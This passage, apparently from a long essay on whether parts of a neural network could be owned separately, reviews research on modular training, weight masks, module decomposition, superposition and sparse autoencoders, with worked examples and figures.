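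That small number also means that most of the network's parameters lay outside the clusters. The separation was also partial in the language models. The researchers separated the weights into and out of the feed-forward neurons, but attention could still mix information from all four clusters through the residual stream. An owner of one cluster would have a narrow interface inside the feed-forward block and the usual wide one everywhere else. It is also not known whether circuits shrink in language models, because measuring them took too much computation for any but the simpler networks.

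Separating the clusters did not give them distinct functions either. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, the researchers found hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry question, with or without modular training. The evidence from GPT-2 is unclear because the paper's main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether the same counts show that modular training makes more or fewer clusters able to handle an input alone.

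Golechha and colleagues conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", and suggest that they may have divided the networks at the wrong level of detail. Their blocks pass the test of a clear boundary because the researchers drew the boundary themselves. The owner of block 2 would have an exact list of neurons, and perhaps only a few connections to watch within a single layer, but no particular function to be responsible for. Weight masks instead start with a chosen function and then select the weights it depends on.

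## Can each function of a network be cut out as its own module?

A company that wants one team to be responsible for a network's arithmetic needs a list of the weights that arithmetic depends on, even if the neurons involved don't form clusters. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) introduced a way to make such lists. The method lists weights rather than neurons because a neuron can do little more than pass numbers along. Two functions may send numbers through the same neuron but use different weights to calculate them, and a list of neurons would then make these separate calculations look shared.

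### Learning a mask

Csordás and colleagues first trained a network on a whole task, such as adding and multiplying, and then froze its weights. Next they chose one function, such as adding, and gave every weight an on/off switch. The complete set of switches is a mask. Under the mask each weight wᵢ becomes

wᵢ′ = bᵢwᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off.

A second round of training adjusts only the switches. Each switch has a number lᵢ and is on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). All of them start at a probability of 0.9, which means an lᵢ of about 2.2. The training uses only examples of addition and minimises

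error on addition + α Σ lᵢ.

The second term pushes every switch towards off, so a switch stays on only if its weight reduces the error by more than the penalty. At the end, the researchers keep every weight whose switch has a probability above one half of being on. They used on/off switches instead of scaling the weights because rescaling could change what the network computes. To choose α, they trained a mask for the whole task, increased the penalty until accuracy started to fall, then lowered it slightly.

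### The same sum, learned twice

One experiment tested whether different functions use different weights. The networks had to add or multiply two numbers below 100, depending on an extra input, and give the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the Jaccard overlap could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication used every weight that addition used.

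An owner learns more from deleting the weights in a mask than from measuring how much the masks overlap. Deleting the addition weights from a simple layered network cut its accuracy from 100 to 13 per cent on addition and to 69 per cent on multiplication. Deleting the multiplication weights left accuracy at 17 per cent on multiplication and 20 per cent on addition. In an LSTM, a network that works in steps and keeps a memory between them, deleting either set ruined both operations. The two functions had partly separate weights, but a team that owned one could not have removed it without damaging the other.

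A second experiment tested whether a network uses the same weights when it has to do the same thing twice. Each network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to give a + b and c + d through separate inputs and outputs. Although one adder would have been enough, these networks learned addition separately for each sum. The masks for the two sums shared few weights, and when the researchers deleted the weights for a + b, the layered network still got c + d right 94 per cent of the time and the LSTM got it right every time.

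Csordás and colleagues also found little weight sharing in networks that learned to classify handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, but the tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights until the network ran out of unused ones.

Their explanation is that to use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring each pair of numbers to the adder in the same format and send the results back to different places. The network can move data only through its weights, which usually alter it, so learning a second adder is easier. This counts against the expectation, in the essay on internal interfaces, that cooperating modules will settle on a consistent format.

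The examples used to define a function also affect which weights are assigned to it. SCAN is a set of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into moves. The researchers trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a selection in which one command never appeared in combination with others. That selection was enough to work out every rule, but the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, so the networks evidently had some weights for particular combinations. In a similar test with school mathematics, masks trained on easy problems lowered accuracy on hard problems that follow the same rules. A team given the "jump" weights identified from simple commands would therefore not own all the weights that the network uses for "jump".

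Masks did find weights that serve particular classes of images, whereas the clusters in the previous section mostly did not. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured the effect on the missing class. Performance on that class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by nearly 100 per cent in a much deeper one, with little effect on the other classes. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify them as birds or ships, probably because all three appear against blue backgrounds. The penalty may exaggerate how separate the classes' weights are, since it can also remove weights that help the other nine classes only slightly.

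### Does the mask find a module or make one?

The layered network that learned arithmetic had more than ten million weights, each with its own switch. With that much freedom, training the mask might assemble an adder from weights that previously did something else. Csordás and colleagues took this possibility seriously because Zhou and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a mask can produce non-trivial performance from a network whose frozen weights are random, even though such a network contains no trained module.

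To check whether the mask had created a new calculation, the researchers applied it to about half of a network's layers and left the others unmasked. If it had, the unmasked layers should have been unable to work with the results. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every configuration, across layered networks, LSTMs, a transformer and a convolutional network. It fell more in the largest layered network on the double addition, but a smaller version behaved like the rest. The researchers suspect that the large network combined several pathways and that the mask cut some of them off halfway.

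Two further controls tested whether the lists were reliable. The researchers trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of network and class pair on CIFAR-10, and the two masks overlapped by 93 per cent on average. They also edited a double-addition network by hand so that its hidden layers could not distinguish the two sums. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers, so the method can detect sharing.

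These controls make it unlikely that training the masks created the calculations. A more direct control would be to train the same masks on an untrained network of the same size and measure how accurate the switches alone can make it. A mask can also find one set of weights that is sufficient for a function and miss others. When the researchers deleted the weights for one sum from the hidden layers of the double-addition networks but left the input and output layers whole, the networks still did both sums correctly about 90 per cent of the time. An owner who deleted every weight on the list might therefore find the function still working.

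### One module for each class

Software engineers started with the more practical question of whether a developer can take the part of a network that recognises the digit 5 and use it somewhere else. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, divided classifiers into one module for each possible answer. To do this, they ran images through the finished network and traced which neurons were active, rather than training a mask.

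To make a module for the digit 3, the method first runs images of 3s and removes the connections of neurons that are inactive on them, stopping before the network becomes too sparse. The remaining network classifies every image as a 3, because it has lost the connections it needs to recognise other digits. The method then runs images of other digits and restores some of the connections that respond to them. It also merges the other nine outputs into a single "not 3" output, whose weights are the average of the originals, and merges the hidden neurons that served only those nine. To classify a new image, the method runs all ten modules on it. If exactly one module recognises the image, that module's digit is the answer. Otherwise, the method uses the answer of the most confident module.

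Accuracy depended heavily on how much was restored. Pan and Rajan tried several rules on 16 networks. Under one rule, the modules in 14 of the networks had an average overlap of 0.14 or less, and together they classified at most 23 per cent of images correctly. In the other two networks, the same rule left overlaps of 0.45 and 0.54, and accuracy was 96 and 84 per cent. Recognising a 3 evidently requires many of the same parts of the network as rejecting an 8.

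The rule they adopted restores only the connections most strongly involved in recognising other classes. The table averages their results for the final modules across four networks on each dataset. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each.

| Images | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the combined modules | Overlap between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.1% | 96.2% | 0.51 |
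| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.61 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.55 |
| Letters A to J (EMNIST) | 91.3% | 92.2% | 0.52 |

Pan and Rajan report an average loss of only 0.01 percentage points, and nine of the 16 networks lost nothing. The average is this low largely because one letter network gained 3.45 points. Without that network, the average loss would be about 0.24 points, which is still small.

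The overlaps, however, suggest that the modules are little more distinct than random selections of the same number of connections. In the nine networks that lost no accuracy, about a third of a module's connections were inactive on average. If two modules each kept a random two thirds of the connections, their overlap would be about 0.5. This comparison is rough because Pan and Rajan compared the values of the weights as well as their positions.

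### Reusing and replacing modules

Pan and Rajan then combined pairs of modules into new two-class models and compared them with models trained from scratch on the same two classes. On average, the recombined modules did at least as well on all four datasets. But the combined shirt and T-shirt modules were right only 52.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 84.7 per cent for a model trained from scratch. These classes look alike, so each module's owner would need to know a good deal about the other's class.

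Convolutional networks posed a different problem. Each small filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so deleting a weight would remove it everywhere. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), Pan and Rajan kept the filters and gave each module a list of the positions to switch off in each layer's output. Across nine networks, accuracy fell by 1.77 percentage points on average, and in the worst case from 85.3 to 78.6 per cent. The average Jaccard index was 0.63, but here it compares each module with the whole original network, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

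Pan and Rajan's example of a repair comes from Google Photos, which once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. They suggest replacing the faulty module with one from a model that doesn't make the mistake. They also consider removing the module, but acknowledge that this would not fix the underlying misclassification.

Modules from different datasets worked together less well. Reuse within one dataset raised accuracy by 2.5 per cent on average compared with training from scratch, but reuse across datasets lowered it by 7.63 per cent. A module for the digit 2, for example, may never have been trained to reject the letter F. Pan and Rajan address this by adjusting each module with examples of the classes that the other modules recognise. A module's interface therefore depends on which modules it is combined with, and it changes whenever someone adds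 another.

*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to translation models. According to *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview by Rajan's own laboratory, adding a module can give a translation model a new language without retraining.

In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), Ngo, Hassan and colleagues change the training itself to produce modules with separate groups of neurons and weights. Each module gives a score for one class. To replace a weak part, they suggest running the old model alongside a better module and using the module's score for that class instead of the old model's. This avoids fitting the module into the old network layer by layer, but the old part remains in the network.

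### Separate modules that still make the same decisions

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that a divided classifier may match the original's accuracy but decide differently on borderline inputs. They therefore test the fifth of inputs on which the original comes closest to choosing another class. A division passes if the combined modules disagree with the original on at most 10 per cent of these inputs, no two modules have an overlap above 0.5, and every module is at least 30 per cent smaller than the original.

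Like Csordás and colleagues, they freeze the weights and train masks, but their masks switch whole neurons on or off, and each module keeps half of the neurons. They compared their masks with existing pruning methods on BERT-small, a small language model they had trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

| Method | Disagreement on borderline inputs | Largest overlap between two modules |
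|---|---|---|
| Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.994 |
| Wanda, removing whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.989 |
| Mutual information, removing whole neurons | 34.9% | 0.867 |
| Learned mask, starting from the size of the weights | 12.7% | 0.922 |
| Learned mask, starting with all neurons equal | 5.2% | 0.363 |

Wanda is a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and by how active their inputs are. Using it to remove individual weights preserved the original network's decisions best, but the 14 resulting modules were nearly identical copies of one smaller network. This division would have looked the most successful if judged by accuracy alone.

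Only the mask in the last row passed, but its maximum of 0.363 is close to the 0.33 expected by chance for modules of this size. The average also obscures one category's weak module, whose output differed from the original's on about half of its borderline inputs. The combined system worked because the other modules compensated, but the owner of that category would have a module that does badly on its own.

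Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decisions when divided, while vision models do not, which is a broad claim for the evidence. The same BERT-small model failed when they trained it to sort news articles into four categories, with 21 per cent disagreement. Both vision models they tested also failed. The researchers call for tests on larger transformers.

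The last two rows also bear on whether masks find existing modules or create them. The network and the function were the same, but the largest overlap was 0.92 from one starting point and 0.36 from the other, so at least part of the boundary comes from the method. Csordás and colleagues got nearly the same list each time, but they were repeating one procedure.

A similar choice arises in larger language models. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes dividing the neurons in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, into 10, 15 or 20 modules. With 10 modules, one covers algorithmic programming, and with 20 it splits into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. The researchers choose the number, and a sensible label doesn't show that a module can be changed separately. Showing that requires ablating the module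 and comparing the effect with that of ablating random groups of neurons of the same size. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) used this comparison to look for domain neurons.

### Who repairs the shared part?

Suppose that ten teams each receive a module from one of Pan and Rajan's digit classifiers. Each team can retrain its module without affecting the other nine. But if each module keeps about two thirds of the original's connections, the average connection appears in six or seven modules. When a fault lies in a part that several modules share, such as neurons that respond wrongly to faint strokes, each of those teams has to find and repair it in its own copy. Programmers have the same problem when they copy code instead of sharing a library. If the teams have changed their copies in different ways, the same repair may not work for all of them.

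The alternative is to leave the network whole and give each team a mask over the same weights. Any change to a shared weight, whether a repair or a mistake, would then immediately affect every team that uses it. A separate team could own the weights that most functions use. In the convolutional networks, that team would own all the filters, and hardly any of its changes would affect only one function.

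Neither arrangement explains how a module works. The owner of the "3" module knows that it recognises 3s, because Pan and Rajan chose that function in advance, but doesn't know how its thousands of connections do this.

Duplication inside a network is harder to manage because nobody made the copies deliberately. If the two adders in the double-addition network had the same fault, the owner of a + b could correct one and leave c + d wrong. The owner could not tell from the mask for a + b that a second adder existed.

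## How superposition makes one neuron serve many features

A hidden second adder causes problems for a team that owns addition. A neuron that does several unrelated jobs also causes problems, because every team whose job depends on it needs it on its list. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 2017 example from Olah and colleagues, a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies.

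A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of a particular person in a text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network may store several features in the same neurons because there are far more useful features than neurons, even though this causes some confusion between them. They called this superposition and tested the idea in very small networks.

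### The toy model

The toy network receives a list x of n numbers, one for each feature, compresses it into a shorter list of m hidden numbers, and tries to recover the original. Its output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a matrix with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Multiplying x by W gives the hidden numbers, and multiplying those by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives one output per feature. The network then adds a constant b to each output, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

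Each feature has the value 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues made features sparse because most real ones are rare: few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, for example. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much a mistake about it costs. Training minimises the total of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

If the directions of two features overlap, the presence of one changes the output for the other, an effect called interference. In a version of the network without ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature, so the network stores the m most important features and ignores the rest. ReLU erases any interference that pushes an absent feature's output below zero, so overlap does harm mainly when several features are present at once. This happens less often when features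 are sparser.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network to store five features in two hidden numbers. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, and at 90 per cent it stored all five.

### Two features in one hidden unit

The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through a version in which each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the hidden unit is x₁ − x₂, the first output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second is ReLU(x₂ − x₁). There are four possible inputs, and each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other.

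| Features present | Hidden unit | Outputs | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | p² |

The network recovers either feature exactly when it appears alone and loses both when they appear together, so the expected error is 2p². If the whole unit goes to the first feature instead, with W = [1, 0], the network misses the second feature every time it appears, and the expected error is p. Sharing is better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

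The comparison is slightly biased towards sharing because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network that stores only the first feature could guess the second one's average value instead of 0. That lowers its error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05, and moves the break-even point from p = 1/2 to p = 1/3. Sharing still gives a much lower error for rare features.

If each feature has an owner, both owners' lists contain the same single unit, so their Jaccard overlap is 1, and switching the unit off erases both features. Neither owner can safely change even one weight. If the first owner changes W from [1, −1] to [−1, −1], the first output is still exactly right on inputs that contain only the first feature, because the network applies the same weight on the way in and on the way out. But the second output on those inputs is now also 1, even though the second feature is absent. An owner who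 checked only the first output on those inputs would approve the change.

Even deleting a feature affects its neighbour. Deleting the first feature gives W = [0, −1], and the network then recovers the second feature correctly whether or not the first is present. This improves the second owner's part, but it also changes how that part behaves when its owner has changed nothing.

### Triangles, pentagons and sudden rearrangements

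With more hidden numbers, training arranges the features in regular shapes. Three equally important features in two dimensions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A feature present alone at full strength produces 1 in its own output and −1/2 in each of the other two. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the feature exactly. If two features are present at full strength, each of their outputs is 1/2. If all three are equally strong, their directions cancel and the hidden numbers are the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading them could tell the two inputs apart.

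Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Two features that point in opposite directions, as in the two-feature example, score 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, and the corners of the triangle score 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.

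Many of these shapes lie at right angles to each other, so features in one shape don't interfere with features in another. This makes the shapes similar to the perfectly insulated rooms in Simon's building, but a shape would still be an awkward part to own because its features tend to be ones that rarely occur together. Features that often occur together interfere most, and training tends to put them in different shapes. In an image classifier that followed this pattern, "fur" and "ear" would go to different owners, while one owner might be responsible for both "fur" and "window".

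Larger groups of related features can look more separate than they are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. Features within each set hardly interfered with each other, but both sets used the same ten dimensions. If each set belonged to a different team, a team that tested only its own inputs would see little interference and no sign that the other team depended on all the same dimensions.

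The arrangement can also change abruptly. In a network with two features and one hidden unit, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these settings, the trained unit represented only the first feature, only the second, or both, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. In another experiment, five equally common features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. When one feature became about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed to two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with the rare feature dropped. If an owner retrained such a network with fewer examples of one feature, the other four might therefore move as well.

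Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of this work. The Redwood team found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind showed mathematically that some of the transitions are gradual. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their model.

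### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can respond to several features without it. Suppose two neurons store two features whose directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere, and rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. An owner could not take over one neuron in this network but could take over one feature's direction, because a change along that direction would not affect the other feature.

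In the basic toy model, the hidden units don't have activation functions, so rotating the hidden space doesn't change any output. To study individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to each hidden unit and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share neurons, while the most important kept their own for longer. When each feature was present 5 to 8 per cent of the time, eight features shared the five neurons, and every neuron was polysemantic.

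Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so two unrelated features may both start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting on the same neuron, so about eight pairs would do so. Pressure to keep few neurons active, or noise in the neurons, can make the overlap permanent.

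How an owner can separate features that share a neuron depends on why they share it. If the sharing is accidental, training the network again from a different start might remove it, and separating the features wouldn't require more neurons. If the network has more features than neurons, the owner has to add neurons or give up some features.

Measurements can also overstate how many features a neuron serves. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) observes that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs may share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be responding to the word itself.

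### Computing with shared neurons

The toy networks so far have only stored features and read them back. If networks stored features in shared form but computed with them separately, a team could still own the weights for one calculation. Elhage and colleagues tested whether computation is separate by training networks to calculate absolute values. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons have room for 20 features, but they gave the networks 100. As the features became sparser, more neurons took part in calculations for several features, until all of them did.

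The weights in one small network show how this works. Some neurons took in two features with unequal weights, for example

h = ReLU(2a − b/2),

and passed h to the output for a with a weight of 1/2 and to the output for b with a weight of 2. When a = 1 and b = 0, h is 2. The output for a is then correctly 1, but the output for b is 4 when it should be 0. Another neuron corrects this by strongly lowering the output for b whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU removes whatever falls below zero. That second neuron cancels a side effect of the sharing, so the team that owns a and the team that owns b would both need it.

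Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a network, described in a survey by Shi and colleagues, that shares neurons far more heavily. Its inputs are on-off features, and it computes whether both features in each pair are present. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it becomes active only when at least two of them are present. To determine whether features 3 and 8 are both present, the network averages all the neurons that take in both. Other pairs can also activate some of those neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are present at once.

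This could be a problem for lists of weights, such as the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained, as well as for lists of neurons. In the network that Hänni and colleagues designed, a neuron that takes in ten features helps to detect all 45 pairs of them, and each of its ten incoming weights is used for nine of those pairs. A mask for any one of the nine pairs would have to include that weight, and a team that changed the weight would affect the other eight pairs.

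The design proves that such networks can exist, but it does not guarantee that training would find one. It is also impractical at ordinary sizes, because the formula for the number of neurons contains a factor of about 25 billion when there are a million input features.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task also rewarded the network for mixing its inputs together, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

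*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the mixing and changed how training penalises errors. According to Shi and colleagues, a network trained on squared errors still served half of the features and dropped the others. When training used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network served all 100 features, though its outputs were somewhat too weak. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The researchers also moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons of another. In every pair tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature, which is good evidence that these groups of neurons produce the features' outputs. A team that owned one of these features would share its neurons with dozens of other features.

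This sharing has a limit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the size of networks that compute in this way. The bounds apply to networks of fixed depth that can be set up to compute any chosen list of d outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of features is present. Ignoring constant factors, storing d on-off features takes about log d dimensions if few are present at once, but computing d outputs takes at least √(d log d) neurons. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that needs √d log d neurons.

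A million outputs would then take about 20 dimensions to store but 4,500 to 20,000 neurons to compute. Computation therefore compresses much less than storage, though even 20,000 neurons would have to serve 50 outputs each. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that real models are probably under strong pressure to fit their calculations into as few neurons as possible.

Superposition is most likely when a network has more to compute than it has neurons for, which may well be true of a large language model trained on text about almost everything. The duplicate adders that Csordás and colleagues found seem to be evidence against superposition, but those networks had more weights than they needed.

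### Whether sparser routing reduces sharing

A mixture-of-experts model might reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that superposition is useful because an ordinary network computes all its neurons for every input, even when most of them are irrelevant. Neurons for German text, for example, don't help with French text. A model that runs only the experts it needs can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, so its features should share neurons less.

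*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this by giving the toy model several experts and a router. Each expert has its own matrix W and a few hidden dimensions. In one comparison, a dense network with six dimensions stored about 10 of 20 features, while a model with three two-dimensional experts stored about 8. Only one expert ran on each input, so features in different experts could not interfere. If someone owned one expert, its features would therefore share dimensions only with each other.

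They also compared networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the researchers divided the dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. The mixture-of-experts networks stayed close to one feature per dimension. The dense network recovered its inputs more accurately, with a loss 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though networks with many experts came close to it. So the experts had less superposition at least partly because they stored fewer features.

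Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the ratio of active to total experts is what matters, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. In the comparison with 100 features, they kept that ratio roughly constant, between a fifth and a quarter, and varied the number and size of the experts. In other experiments, they added experts of a fixed size and ran one at a time. This made the routing sparser but also gave the network more dimensions overall, which would reduce sharing anyway.

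Two further differences matter for ownership. First, Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert more "monosemantic" when its features interfere less, so its individual neurons may still respond to several features each. Second, the toy router's input has a separate number for each feature, whereas a language model's router selects experts based on the residual stream, where features may already be in superposition. Experts in real models may therefore specialise in mixtures of features that share directions.

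### From toy networks to language models

Experiments on toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and does so when features are numerous and sparse. Researchers could establish this because they made the features themselves and could compare each one with the model's output for it. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers can't run the same test there, and the evidence for superposition in language models is indirect.

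Some of the evidence from trained language models fits the toy model well. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in the first feed-forward block of a transformer are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this block separates different uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German. Each use is rare, and the toy model predicts heavy sharing for rare features. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued from a toy model that if interference causes much of a network's prediction error, the error should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m increases. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu's group then fitted an exponent of 0.91 to openly available language models, close to the predicted 1. That agreement is suggestive, but other causes could produce a similar curve.

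Simple counts of shared neurons are weaker evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the most active 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 for each class in several datasets. For IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the sets of neurons for the two classes overlapped by more than 60 per cent, which the paper treats as a high degree of polysemanticity. But both classes are film reviews, so neurons that respond to film vocabulary would appear in both sets even if each served only one feature.

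Other parts of the toy model may not carry over to real networks. Real features vary in frequency and importance and depend on each other in complicated ways, and Elhage and colleagues were much less confident that the regular shapes would appear in large networks. The model also gives each feature one direction, but studies of language models have found some quantities that follow curves and some concepts that take up several dimensions. An owner also can't learn from a toy experiment how many features share a typical neuron in a particular language model.

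Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network with superposition as a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Teams could divide the larger network's neurons by feature, which they could not do with the real ones. They would first need a list of the features and their directions, which researchers have since tried to extract from language models with sparse autoencoders.

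## Features and circuits as the parts to be owned

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of candidate features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Researchers run text through the language model and record the residual stream at one layer. For each token, the autoencoder takes this list of numbers, x, and approximates it as

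x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, fᵢ is how active that entry is, and b is a constant. An entry in the dictionary is a latent, and researchers treat it as an estimate of one of the model's features. The autoencoder calculates each fᵢ much as a neuron would, with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so fᵢ is never negative. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

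The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, which keeps most latents at zero. Without that penalty, the autoencoder could copy the stream perfectly using meaningless directions.

The penalty λf also distorts the list. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength a along a direction of length 1. The value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is recorded as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less is recorded as zero. A weak feature can therefore be missing from the list even if the model uses it.

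Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest autoencoder and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest therefore had about 12 million live latents.

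### What the latents respond to

One latent is active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to mistakes in computer code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that it is active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

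The researchers also forced latents to chosen values while the model ran. When they set the code-error latent to three times its usual maximum, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they made it strongly negative, the model responded to faulty code by predicting the output that correct code would have produced. A third latent responds to functions that add. When they forced it on, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

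Single neurons would have given a different list. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

A latent such as the one for code errors comes closer to passing the tests of separate explanation and separate change than any cluster of neurons in the earlier experiments. But the most striking effects came from activations three to ten times the strongest the researchers had observed, so they are weak evidence of what a small correction would do. The researchers also found it much easier to check that a concept is present whenever its latent is active than that the latent is active whenever the concept is present. They suspect that many other latents represent other kinds of code error, so the owner of this one couldn't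 promise that every code error would activate it.

### Where one feature ends and the next begins

The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. This is called feature splitting, and it makes the boundary of "San Francisco" depend on how many latents the researchers chose to train, a problem that modules of neurons also had.

Splitting can also leave gaps in a general latent's coverage when a more specific latent takes over some of its cases, which is called feature absorption. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for cities in the United States except New York and Los Angeles. Its owner might reasonably label it "US cities", test it on Chicago and Boston, and miss the exceptions. The same researchers looked for a latent that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model,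 say the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and no latent was active on all twelve.

Other concepts have no latent at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends mainly on how often it occurs in the training text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

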